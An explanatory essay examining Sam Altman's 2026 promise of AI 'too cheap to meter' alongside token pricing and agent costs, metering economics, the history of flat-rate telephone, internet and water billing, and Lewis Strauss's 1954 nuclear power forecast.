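# Sam Altman's "too cheap to meter" and the promise of abundant intelligence at the BlackRock summit, March 2026

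## How AI is sold, and when a meter is worth having

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 11 March 2026, at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock in Washington, he said that OpenAI wants to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase from a 1954 forecast about atomic power. Less than two minutes later he said that people would buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter", as they buy electricity or water. Both remarks are in Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. They seem to clash, because a meter measures how much each customer uses so that the seller can charge for it, and if something is too cheap to meter, measuring its use shouldn't be worth the trouble. How serious the clash is depends on what AI costs to supply and what anyone gains by measuring its use.

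### Tokens, list prices and subscriptions

AI companies measure use in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. In English, a token is roughly four characters or three quarters of a word, according to the *Pricing* page of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A 300-word page is therefore about 400 tokens.

Software developers, and many large firms, pay by the token. Prices are listed in dollars per million tokens and are lower for input (the text a customer sends) than for output (the text the model produces). In late November 2026, OpenAI's price page for developers, *Flagship models*, listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices as Astra's for that company's most capable generally available model. OpenAI's rate card for business customers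 lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, an eightieth of the price of Astra. A customer can also ask a model to reason for longer before it answers, which raises the bill because it uses more tokens, though the price per token stays the same.

Most individuals never see any of this, because they use a free version or pay a flat monthly rate for a subscription. OpenAI's subscriptions still have five-hour and weekly limits on some kinds of use, and switching to a faster mode uses up the allowance two and a half times as quickly. So the company measures subscribers' use too, but it doesn't charge them by the amount they use, at least until the allowance runs out.

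### What a chat and an agent task cost

A short chat with a 150-word question and a 300-word answer uses 200 input tokens and 400 output tokens. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the question costs $0.0016 and the answer $0.016, for a total of a little under two cents. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, those count as output and add four cents. On GPT-6 Luna, the same chat without the reasoning costs about a fiftieth of a cent.

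An agent is an AI system that works through many steps by itself, and its bill is quite different. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large programming jobs, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of the office chat program Slack. The paper estimated that each job would take a human expert between 40 and 400 hours. The agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt over 1,300 attempts, with a median of 7.6 million and a maximum of 877 million. Only about 0.5 percent of the tokens were output.

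The input is so large because an agent works in rounds, and the model receives the whole history of the job again in each round. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, then after 100 rounds the agent has sent 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 100,000 tokens, or 5.05 million, though only 100,000 of them were new. To keep this affordable, the companies cache (store) text that a model has already processed and charge much less for reading it again. For Claude Fable 5.2, cached tokens cost $0.20 per million to read. Adding new text to the cache costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than ordinary input.

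The table below shows what the jobs from Desai and colleagues would cost at these rates. Output is assumed to be 0.5 percent of each job, and in the last column 95 percent of the input is also assumed to be re-reading.

| Task | Tokens | Cost with no caching | Cost with 95% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat | 600 | $0.018 | – |
| Agent task, median | 7.6 million | $62 | $7 |
| Agent task, average | 27.2 million | $222 | $24 |
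| Agent task, largest | 877 million | $7,200 | $780 |

With caching, the average job costs as much as about 1,400 short chats. The token counts come from models from the first half of 2026, and newer models may need more or fewer tokens. Customers also pay for failed attempts, and every system that Desai and colleagues tested succeeded in fewer than 30 percent of its attempts.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found a gap of the same order on smaller jobs. They ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each, and an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. The cost was also hard to predict. When the same model repeated a problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the token counts differed by a factor of thirty. They also asked the models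 to estimate their own token use in advance. The estimates correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best), and every model's were too low.

### Fixed and marginal cost

These are all prices, which can differ greatly from what one more answer costs the company. An AI company uses its compute, or processing power, for two things. Training builds a model, which is a file of numbers, by running a very large number of processors for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Training is a fixed cost, which the company bears however much people then use the model. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit of use, comes from inference. If processors are standing idle anyway, the marginal cost is little more than the electricity.

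Some invented figures show how far marginal cost can be from the price a company needs to break even. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $0.50 per million tokens to run. If customers buy 500 trillion tokens over its life, training adds $2 per million, so the company has to charge $2.50 to break even. If they buy ten times as many, it can charge $0.70. The marginal cost is $0.50 in both cases, and a company that charged only that would never recover the $1 billion it spent on training.

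A company can recover a fixed cost without charging by the unit, for instance through a monthly fee or advertising. So something can be too cheap to meter even if it isn't free and is expensive to build, but its marginal cost has to be low.

### The test for a meter

How low? A meter is useful because it stops people from using things they hardly want. Without one, a person goes on using the service until the next unit is worth nothing to him. Call that amount Q0. If he has to pay the marginal cost c for each unit, he stops sooner, at the unit that is worth just c to him. Call that amount Q1. The units between Q1 and Q0 are the wasteful ones, since each costs c to supply and is worth less than c to the user. Their worth runs from c down to zero, so if demand falls in a straight line they are worth half of c on average, and the average loss on each is the other half. Hence

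waste ≈ ½ × c × (Q0 − Q1).

The meter removes this waste, but measuring and billing cost M. The meter is worth having only if the waste is larger than M.

Suppose a customer uses 100 units a month when they are free, and 20 fewer for every $0.10 added to the price, and suppose M is $2 a month. If the marginal cost is $0.10, charging that price cuts use from 100 units to 80. The waste without a meter is ½ × $0.10 × 20 = $1, so the meter isn't worth $2. If the marginal cost is $0.30, use falls to 40, the waste without a meter is ½ × $0.30 × 60 = $9, and the meter is worth having. The break-even point is a marginal cost of about 14 cents. Tripling the marginal cost makes the waste nine times as large because it triples both the loss per unit and the number of wasted units. For the same reason, the case for a meter weakens quickly as marginal cost falls.

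The example assumes that the seller charges exactly the marginal cost. A list price that also covers training is higher, so metering deters some use that is worth more than it costs. Suppose the marginal cost is still $0.10 but the price is $0.30. The customer then stops at 40 units instead of the efficient 80, which loses ½ × $0.20 × 40 = $4. Together with the $2 for the meter, that makes a $6 loss to prevent $1 of waste.

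M includes the expense of running the charging system and the time and thought it demands of users. Levinson and Odlyzko (2008) counted both in *Too Expensive to Meter*, which collected cases from transport and communication where charging turned out to be costly. For AI, the expense of running the system is probably small, since the companies' computers count tokens anyway. The demand on users may not be small, because a customer who starts an agent without knowing whether it will cost $7 or $70 has reason to worry.

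At the prices above, the test gives different results for chats and agents. If list prices are at least as high as running costs, a subscriber who sends 100 more short chats a month because they are free to him wastes at most 88 cents. One who runs ten more agent tasks of average size for the same reason may waste $120. An M of $2 would rule out a meter in the first case and easily justify one in the second.

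### When capacity is full

So far c has been the cost of running the machines a little more. That is right only while there are machines to spare. When every processor is busy, serving one request displaces another, and the true cost is the value of the displaced request.

If the running cost in the worked example is one cent and there is spare capacity, the waste is ½ × $0.01 × 2, or one cent a month, and no meter could be worth having. If capacity runs out and the people the company turns away are willing to pay $0.30 a unit, then c is $0.30, the waste is $9 again, and the meter is worth having, although the electricity costs no more than before. "Too cheap to meter" therefore requires spare capacity as well as low running costs. Altman said at the summit that OpenAI had always been short of capacity.

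A seller can ration without a meter by making people queue or by capping what each of them may use. A cap is crude because it stops a subscriber whose next request is worth $5 to her as well as one whose next request is worth a cent. OpenAI's price page lists a 40 percent discount for customers who let a job wait up to eight hours, and a rate three times the standard one for its fastest service on the newest models. Prices like these ration more subtly by moving work out of busy hours, and OpenAI would have less reason to use them if processors were always available.

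### Flat rates in telephone and internet service

Telephone companies and internet providers faced the same choice, and experts mostly advised them to charge by use. A 1905 investigation of New York's telephone service called unlimited calling unjust to small users and financially unsound. Yet most American households made local calls for a flat monthly fee throughout the twentieth century. In *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2000) reports that Americans spent 36.9 minutes per person per day on the telephone in 1997, compared with 12.7 in Britain and 10.6 in France and Japan. American telephone companies took in 2.86 percent of national income and British ones 2.51 percent, so Americans paid only slightly more for much more calling. Countries differ in more than their telephone tariffs, but such differences can't explain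 why the number of calls per line in Britain fell by about a third when it began to charge for local calls in 1920.

Customers also preferred flat rates even when paying by the call would have cost them less. In the 1970s the Bell System, then the dominant American telephone company, offered people a choice between a low monthly fee with charges for extra calls and a higher fee with none. Most kept the flat rate, including a majority, typically over 60 percent, of those who made almost no calls and would have saved the most by switching. Later studies of the trials found that people did this because they wanted protection from a sudden large bill, overestimated how much they used the telephone, and disliked having to ask themselves whether each call was worth the money. The first and third reasons belong in M, and they suggest that M can be much larger than the cost of sending out bills.

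The online service AOL replaced hourly charges with a flat rate in October 1996. It had resisted the change because it feared that use would rise. Its customers had been spending 14 minutes a day online, and a year later they spent about 40. For some months AOL's network could not carry the load. Subscribers who failed to get through sued, and the company had to stop recruiting new ones until it had added capacity. AOL later came to welcome the extra time its customers spent online.

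The most careful test of metering came from the Internet Demand Experiment (INDEX) at the University of California, Berkeley, in the late 1990s. The project ran five pricing experiments, in which people paid for internet access by time, by volume, by a mixture of the two, or at a flat rate (Altmann, Rupp and Varaiya, 2000). Odlyzko obtained the raw data for one phase with 56 participants. The participants had a week of free service at home, then paid for every megabyte for six weeks, at prices the researchers varied between 0.1 and 20 cents.

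In the free week they downloaded an average of 193 megabytes each. The average was 143 at prices below one cent per megabyte, and 64 at prices between one and two cents. Raising the price further made much less difference. Even at two cents per megabyte, the average free week's use would have cost only about $4. Each average for paid use rests on about 14 weeks of one person's use, so those averages are rough. The free week also always came first, so some of the early downloading may have been due to novelty.

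With a marginal cost of 1.5 cents, these figures give a waste of ½ × $0.015 × (193 − 64), or about 97 cents per person per week. A meter that cost less than that would have been worth having. The project's own researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Providing Internet access* (1999), where they called flat rates very inefficient because they waste resources and make light users subsidise heavy ones.

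Odlyzko drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. He thought it implausible that people cared so little about a quarter of their downloads that a charge of half a cent would put them off. He argued that they more likely disliked being on a meter at all. If he is right, much of what they gave up was worth more to them than it cost to supply, and part of the drop from 193 to 143 should be counted in M, not as waste. The formula can't settle this because it uses only the fall in use. But another part of the experiment supports Odlyzko's explanation. When participants could pay a fixed fee to avoid the meter, they were willing on average to pay considerably more than the meter would have charged them.

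Sellers have their own reason to prefer flat rates, which can bring in more money than charging by use. Odlyzko gives the example of Alice, who wants two megabytes a month from each of ten websites. The first site's two megabytes are worth $0.40 to her, the second's $0.80, and so on up to $4.00. With a single price per megabyte, her provider can earn at most $12, because any price high enough to profit from her favourite sites drives her away from the others. A flat fee of $22 captures the full value of all ten. This works only if the provider guesses her limit correctly and the extra traffic costs it almost nothing.

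That last condition often fails. New York City used to charge households a flat rate for water, but began moving them to meters when supply and sewage treatment ran short. Use fell by 20 to 50 percent where meters were installed. In *Will Smart Pricing Finally Take Off?*, Odlyzko (2014) defended flat rates for wired networks, whose capacity was growing faster than people could fill it. He expected companies to keep restraining the use of mobile data, because radio capacity was short of what people would use, though with fairly simple tariffs. One such tariff, introduced by AT&T Wireless in 1998, sold calls in large blocks of minutes and did so well that competitors had to copy it. An AI subscription with a weekly allowance is similar to a block of minutes.

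The case for flat rates is weaker for AI agents than for the telephone, because one person can set several agents going and leave them to run overnight. People on unlimited telephone plans run out of things to say, and AOL's customers were online for only about an hour a day in early 2000, even though extra time was free. Bai and colleagues say a subscription works for ChatGPT because a typical user gets through a predictable and limited number of tokens.

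## The 1954 forecast of electricity too cheap to meter, and what became of it

Altman took the phrase from Lewis Strauss, and said at the summit that it "didn't quite work". Strauss was chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that ran the American nuclear weapons programme and was also meant to develop civilian atomic power. He used the phrase on 16 September 1954, at a dinner of the National Association of Science Writers in New York. The United States then had no commercial nuclear power station. President Eisenhower had started the groundbreaking for the first one, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, ten days earlier, and it sent no power to the grid until December 1957.

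### The speech and the broadcast

Strauss was a financier, not a scientist. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*, he had hoped to study physics, but because of a recession he sold shoes for the family firm instead, and he later made a fortune in investment banking. He kept a romantic view of what atomic energy could do for the country.

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, agency historian Thomas Wellock reproduces the passage. Strauss first listed what atomic science had brought "in 15 short years", including the transmutation of elements, "unlimited power" and the use of radioactive tracers to study living cells. He then said it was not too much to expect that "our children" would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" in their homes. They would also know of great famines only from history, travel very fast and with little danger by sea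 and air, and live far longer than their parents. He called this a forecast for "an age of peace".

Electricity was one item in a list of hopes, and Strauss attached no date or price to it. He had also said he wasn't speaking for the Commission. "A serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions," he told the writers, but as a person he suffered from "no such inhibition". The next day's New York Times put the forecast in its headline under Strauss's name, without that caveat.

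Two weeks before the dinner, Corbin Allardice (1954), in *National Association of Science Writers Address*, advised Strauss to talk about radioactive fallout from hydrogen bombs. Allardice headed the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission. He expected all the wire services and the main city newspapers to attend, and saw a chance to answer columnists who had attacked Strauss and the Commission's security programme. He enclosed draft remarks on fallout, an awkward subject that year because an American test in March had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. He wrote nothing about cheap electricity. Wellock found that Strauss's staff had suggested topics such as the new Atomic Energy Act, Shippingport and medical isotopes, so Strauss may well have come up with the famous sentence himself.

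A few days later, reporters on the broadcast *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about the quotation and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He stood by it, saying he expected his children and grandchildren to have power "too cheap to be metered", and that this was already true of water. He said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. He had had several days to reconsider the remark, so it is hard to attribute this answer to after-dinner enthusiasm.

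### What happened to unmetered water

The comparison with water makes the forecast less extravagant than it sounds. Before 1986, New York City metered water only at commercial and industrial properties, according to City Journal's *How to Keep New York's Water Running*. Most householders paid a "frontage" charge, which depended on the size of the building and the number of people and plumbing fixtures in it. Branko Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, suggests that Strauss, who had spent much of his career in New York, may have had this arrangement in mind. On that reading, he meant that households would pay a flat charge and use as much electricity as they liked, not that electricity would be free.

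New York later gave up the arrangement, which weakens the comparison. A 1985 local law required owners to install meters when they built or renovated, and in 1988 the city began installing them everywhere else (Paige, 2024, *New York City's Water And Sewer System*, for the city's Independent Budget Office). Landlords of rent-regulated buildings sued to stop the programme and lost (Landlord v. Tenant, *Water Board Can Require Meter Installation*).

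Until the 1960s New York City met rising demand for water by adding supply. Each expansion led to more use, and by the early 1990s New Yorkers were using 20 percent more water per person than other Americans and twice as much as Europeans. Sewage treatment added to the cost of every extra gallon, and since 1993 the sewer charge has been 159 percent of the water charge. Delivering a gallon already in the reservoir cost little, but the city could not keep enlarging the system for people who had no reason to conserve.

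Between 1979 and 2021 the city's total water use fell by 35 percent, although its population grew. Metering was only part of the reason, because the city also paid owners to replace 1.3 million toilets from 1994 to 1997, which saved 90 million gallons a day. CNYC (1999), an association of housing cooperatives and condominiums, reported that metering had cut use in private homes, where the resident pays the bill, but not always in apartment buildings, where residents may never see it.

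Flat rates did not disappear either. Owners of larger apartment buildings had worried about unpredictable bills, so the city let them choose a fixed annual charge for each apartment. These charges made up 24 percent of all water billing in 2020. When metered bills were calculated per apartment or house, 82 percent were below the fixed charge. Paige suggests that some owners who chose the fixed charge have heavy users in their buildings and others are paying extra for certainty, much as the Bell System's flat-rate customers did.

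### Doubts in the 1950s

Few people who knew the electricity business agreed with Strauss. In 1951 General Electric's director of research, C. G. Suits, had called atomic power "expensive power, not cheap power as the public has been led to believe". Arjun Makhijani (2004) quotes him in *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities* and says that several government and company studies had reached similar conclusions by 1954. Months before the speech, the Commission had told Congress that reactors might in time produce power at about the same cost as conventional plants, a cost at which utilities would still have needed meters.

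The utilities disliked the forecast. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade journal *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make it harder for utilities to explain their charges, and added that the industry would meanwhile welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one".

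Some people were optimistic about the cost of nuclear power. William Laurence, the science reporter of the New York Times, heard the speech and wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete. At an industry conference that October, an engineer from the Fluor Corporation gave a talk titled "Competitive Nuclear Power–Now". But even they claimed only that nuclear power could match or beat coal, a much smaller claim than Strauss's. Morgan Brown of the Canadian Nuclear Society later collected dozens of statements from the period. According to Atomic Insights' *Too Cheap to Meter*, an essay by a supporter of nuclear power, they show that most of the industry expected a struggle to compete with fossil fuels. James Ramey, who later became a commissioner, said that nobody had taken Strauss very seriously.

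Makhijani, who opposes nuclear power, goes further, calling the forecast part of a propaganda effort that the government knew to be false. The studies he cites show that officials had good reason to doubt the forecast, but not that Strauss did doubt it. An agency trying to deceive people would also be unlikely to have given Congress the modest estimate in public.

Strauss's later conduct fits wishful thinking better. In June 1956 he opposed a plan in Congress for the government to build many atomic power stations to keep ahead of the Soviet Union. According to The Press' *Development of Atom Power* (1956), he said the United States had plenty of conventional power and should not commit itself to the "uneconomic types of reactors" then available. Instead, it should build experimental prototypes and look for the safest and cheapest design. Apparently he still believed in cheap atomic power,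 but thought nobody yet knew how to build a reactor that could provide it.

### Whether Strauss meant fusion

Defenders of the nuclear industry have often said that Strauss was talking about fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, as a hydrogen bomb does. No commercial power station has ever used fusion. All commercial reactors work by fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. If Strauss meant fusion, the cost of fission plants has no bearing on his forecast.

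The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, argued in 1980 that Strauss had meant fusion power, relying on his son, former Commission staff and a biographer. In 1954 the Commission was running a secret fusion programme, Project Sherwood, which Strauss championed. He could not mention it in public, and the Forum argued that this was why he named no source of power in the passage. It added that he knew ordinary nuclear power would not be economical for some years, and that he thought his vision might have to wait for his "children's, children's, children".

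Wellock looked for support for this account in Strauss's papers at the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library and found none. The speech discussed at length the discovery of fission, its products and its economic prospects, and Wellock found no hint in it of a new source of power. Strauss repeated the forecast on *Meet the Press* in answer to a question about atomic piles, which are fission reactors. In August 1955, when he was free to talk about fusion, he warned that there had been no breakthrough and that it was a very long-range prospect. For the Forum's account to be right, he would have had to be hopeful about fusion in private and pessimistic about it in public, less than a year apart.

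The wording of the speech also counts against the Forum. Just before the forecast, Strauss quoted Lawrence Hafstad, who directed the Commission's work on fission reactors. Asked when the country would have industrial atomic power, Hafstad would say in 5 to 15 years, depending on how hard it tried. Strauss then put "unlimited power" among the results of the past 15 years, a period that began with the discovery of fission. (Terzic's essay quotes the sentences in a different order, which makes the 15 years look like a deadline for the forecast.)

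Allardice's memo adds a little support for the view that Strauss meant fission. It doesn't mention fusion power, and because it was classified, secrecy alone need not have kept the subject out. But Allardice was writing about fallout, so the omission would mean little without Wellock's other evidence, which is strong enough to treat the forecast as one about fission. The Forum was right that Strauss spoke for himself and that the industry had promised no such thing.

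### Why cheap fuel was not enough

Uranium did turn out to be cheap for the energy it yields, but fuel is only part of the cost of electricity. Makhijani estimates that if fuel had been free, households and small businesses would still have paid 85 percent of what they paid for electricity, and the largest industrial users 60 percent. That money covered generating equipment and the wires that carry power to customers. Even these savings depend on a reactor costing no more to build than a coal-fired boiler.

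Terzic replies that the case for metering depends on how much the bill varies with use, not on its total, since a utility can recover construction costs through a flat charge. He supposes that fuel and other running costs are 4 to 5 percent of the cost of producing nuclear power, and that production is 40 percent of the customer's bill, which makes running costs 1.6 to 2 percent of the bill. If metering also costs about 2 percent of the bill, he says, a nuclear utility could reasonably have done without it.

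These figures are assumed, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. The test for a meter makes the reasoning look even stronger, because only half the running cost of the extra units counts as waste. If running costs and metering each make up 2 percent of the bill, a household would have to use three times as much electricity without a meter as with one before the wasted fuel cost more than the meter.

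As with AI, this holds only while there is spare capacity. Once power stations are running at full capacity, the cost of one more unit includes a share of the cost of a new plant, which is very large for a reactor. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from reactors and still meters household use.

The essay on Atomic Insights suggests that a nuclear utility could get around the difficulty by charging each customer a flat fee based on the maximum power they may draw at one time, and installing a device to enforce that limit. Customers could then run their appliances all day for the same price. The utility would know how much capacity it had to build, and a household that wanted to run the oven, dryer and washing machine together would pay more than one that didn't. Electricity would then be unmetered in Strauss's sense, but the fee would still depend on what the reactors cost to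 build.

### The rise in construction costs

American reactors became much more expensive just as utilities were ordering them in large numbers. Shangwei Liu (2025), in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, puts the cost at $1 to $2 per watt of capacity in the early 1970s and $4 to $10 by the late 1980s, in 2020 dollars. At those rates, the cost of a large 1,000-megawatt reactor rose from $1–2 billion to $4–10 billion. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction, and that interest grew as reactors took longer to build.

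The table shows roughly what such costs add to each kilowatt-hour of electricity. It assumes the owner pays 7 percent of the construction cost each year in interest and repayment. It also assumes the reactor runs 90 percent of the time, a high figure for the older plants, so one watt of capacity produces about 7.9 kilowatt-hours a year.

| Reactor | Construction cost per watt | Cost added to each kilowatt-hour |
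|---|---|---|
| US, early 1970s | $1.50 | 1.3 cents |
| US, late 1980s | $7 | 6.2 cents |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 | $15 | 13.3 cents |

The owner has to pay this cost before buying any uranium, and it doesn't fall if customers use less electricity. Utilities had also overestimated how many reactors they would need. In the summer of 1982, American generating capacity was about 75 gigawatts below what they had forecast five years earlier. A half-finished reactor was then a large fixed cost spread over too few customers.

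The Federation of American Scientists counted fifty nuclear plants in operation in the United States in 1975 and another 150 under construction or on order. Between 1972 and 1983, utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice the number of coal units they cancelled. They had invested almost $10 billion in 26 of the abandoned sites. Orders stopped after 1977 and did not resume for decades, according to *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs* from the anti-nuclear group WISE International.

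The revival did not go well either. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* estimated that, without subsidies or a charge on carbon dioxide, power from a new reactor would cost about 35 percent more than power from a new coal plant and 30 percent more than power from gas. The estimate covered all the costs the owner has to recover, including a return for investors.

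Georgia Power and its partners went ahead with two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, Units 3 and 4. They chose a new Westinghouse design that nobody had built in the United States. Faulty components and wiring problems delayed the work, Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and the utilities had to take over construction. They finished in 2024, seven years late, at a cost of $36.8 billion, according to Inside Climate News' *Two Years After Completion, Plant Vogtle Still Looms Over the Nuclear Debate*. The original estimate was $14 billion, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

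Vogtle's two new reactors can supply about a million homes, so they cost nearly $37,000 per home. If unmetered customers used a fifth more electricity when every plant was already at full capacity, building enough reactors at the same cost to serve them would take more than $7,000 per household. The federal government guaranteed $12 billion of the project's loans, which lowered the interest. Even so, according to WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*, Vogtle's electricity will never be cheaper than the power its owners could have got elsewhere.

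### Whether costs had to rise

Supporters of nuclear power often blame American regulation and management, rather than the technology, for the failure of Strauss's forecast, and they have some good evidence. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, compared construction costs from the 1960s to the 2000s. Costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France, while in China they had halved by the early 2000s and have changed little since. South Korea also brought its costs down. China usually builds a reactor in five to six years, about half as long as in France or the United States.

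Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in American costs to stricter rules, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but also to more expensive labour and materials and to designing each plant afresh. Stricter rules often forced builders to change designs midway through construction and redo work. Bad management also contributed. In one study they cite, workers stood idle for up to three quarters of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, or because different trades were in each other's way. France's costs rose when it moved from a proven American design to its own larger and more complex ones.

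Delay alone probably explains less of the cost overruns than people suppose. In an older study, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an extra 18 months in licensing and construction would add about 7 percent to the cost of a reactor's electricity. At that rate, a seven-year delay like Vogtle's would add about a third, but the cost of building Vogtle rose to more than two and a half times the estimate. The comparison is crude, because interest rates have changed and the study priced only the lost time. But it suggests that redesign, repeated work and other problems during the delays cost more than the waiting.

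China's lower costs came partly from steady rules, cheap state loans and a guaranteed market. Liu and colleagues consider the most important factor to be the switch from imported parts to Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?* argues that predictable licensing, help with financing and modular designs could also lower costs in the United States.

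Liu is more cautious. He says the data do not show how much of China's advantage comes from wages, scale, finance or hidden subsidies. Most of the savings came with the first few reactors of a design, and building more brought little further improvement, unlike with solar panels. China's newest designs have pushed costs up again. Exchange rates and inflation also make it risky to compare costs directly between countries, so the direction of change in each country is better evidence than the gap between them.

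So the critics of American regulation can fairly claim that nuclear power could have been a good deal cheaper, but not that it would have become too cheap to meter, as Strauss had forecast. Even if American reactors had stayed at $1.50 per watt, they would have added over a cent to each kilowatt-hour, and households would still have had to pay for staff, turbines and wires.

### From taunt to slogan

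Opponents of nuclear power used the phrase against it, usually without mentioning that Strauss had been speaking for himself. WISE International wrote that "too cheap to meter" soon became "too expensive to build". Makhijani opened his paper with the forecast, and Power Magazine played on it with the title *Too Dumb to Meter*. In 2003 Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, complained that the "unfortunate quote" had plagued nuclear power since its early days. He then argued that Strauss had been referring to fusion.

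Other people had begun to use the phrase about communications, where flat rates were already common. In 2008 a writer on the political blog Daily Kos quoted Strauss and noted that his own internet and telephone services weren't metered. The following year Chris Anderson, the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, published an article there called "Tech Is Too Cheap to Meter". People had used Strauss's forecast to mock engineers for decades, but Anderson used the phrase seriously, telling businesses it was time to "manage for abundance, not scarcity".

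## Altman's promises of cheap and abundant intelligence, 2021 to February 2026

Altman was promising abundance years before the BlackRock summit, at first without Strauss's phrase. In his writing, abundance covers three claims: a unit of AI will cost very little, there will be enough compute for everyone who wants to use AI at that price, and most people will share in the gains, not only those who own AI companies. Any of these could come true without the others. AI could be cheap but always in short supply, or it could be cheap and plentiful while people who lost their jobs to it ended up poorer.

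### Cheap labour and a tax on wealth

Altman (2021) published *Moore's Law for Everything* on 16 March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. Moore's law is the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, prices would fall by 97 percent in ten years.

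He expected this to happen through cheap labour. Labour is the main cost at many stages of production, so as AI took over the work, the price of many kinds of labour would "fall toward zero" and the price of goods would also fall. In his example, robots use solar power to build a house on land you already own, from materials they dig up there, so the house costs little more than renting the robots. If other robots made those robots, the rent is low too. Altman thought programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within the next decade, and do almost everything in the decades after that. He gave no date for the halving of prices.

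Altman didn't think low prices would be enough. He expected power to shift from workers to the owners of companies and land, and thought that without new policies most people would "end up worse off than they are today". He therefore proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and privately held land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and share the proceeds among all adults. He assumed that American companies, then worth $50 trillion, and land, worth $30 trillion, would both double in value over ten years and lose 15 percent because of the tax. A 2.5 percent share of the resulting $136 trillion, divided among 250 million adults, comes to about $13,600 a year each, close to the $13,500 Altman gave.

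Karpf, a critic of the ideology behind such forecasts, called the essay a manifesto that nobody had properly stress-tested. Its house example assumes that the buyer already has the land. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (October 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman how soon AI would make homes cheaper. Altman replied that housing looked "super hard" and that he didn't think AI could directly solve the problem anytime soon. He still expected food and healthcare to get cheaper.

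### The price per token

By 2024, OpenAI's price list made Altman's claims easier to check. On 18 July 2024 the company released a small model called GPT-4o mini, which Altman presented on X as a step towards intelligence too cheap to meter. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), doesn't contain that phrase, but it commits the company to continue "driving down costs". It lists prices of 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens, so developers still paid for each token. At those prices, a dollar bought about 3,700 short chats of 200 input and 400 output tokens.

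Two months later, in an essay called *The Intelligence Age*, Altman warned that without enough infrastructure AI would be a scarce resource that people fight wars over, and "mostly a tool for rich people". To prevent this, he argued, the world had to make compute cheap and abundant, which would take a lot of energy and chips. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) treated the passage as an admission that the new age might have "distribution problems". Fast Company Middle East's *The problem with Sam Altman's vision for a 'shared prosperity' from AI* objected that even if he was right about the bright future, the benefits might be uneven. The objection is fair, and Altman had made much the same point in 2021. Abundant compute would stop the rich from outbidding everyone else for access, but it wouldn't replace lost wages.

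In *Three Observations*, posted on 9 February 2025, Altman wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every 12 months. OpenAI had already made a similar claim when it announced GPT-4o mini, saying that the cost per token had fallen 99 percent since a weaker model from 2022. Altman compared his rate with Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling every 18 months. Over five years, costs would fall about tenfold under Moore's law and 100,000-fold at Altman's rate.

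His evidence was that the price per token had dropped "about 150x" between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But according to Outlook Business' *AI Usage Cost Falls 10x Every 12 Months*, the list price fell from $30 to $5 per million input tokens and from $60 to $15 per million output tokens, which is only a sixfold drop for input and a fourfold drop for output. Altman probably had GPT-4o mini in mind, which was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output.

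A 150-fold fall in price over 16 months is more than fortyfold a year, while the fall to GPT-4o works out at three- to fivefold a year, so neither comparison gives tenfold. GPT-4o mini also may not have been at the same "level" as GPT-4. OpenAI reported that people preferred GPT-4o mini's chat answers, but that is only one kind of test. The tenfold rate may be right, but Altman's example doesn't establish it.

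His other two observations explain why he expected spending on AI to grow even as its price fell. One was that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. His promised tenfold yearly fall in price is for a fixed level of intelligence. If each step takes ten times the resources and the best model improves by one step a year, a customer who always wants the best model pays the same as before. Altman also thought the value of each further step rises so steeply that there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

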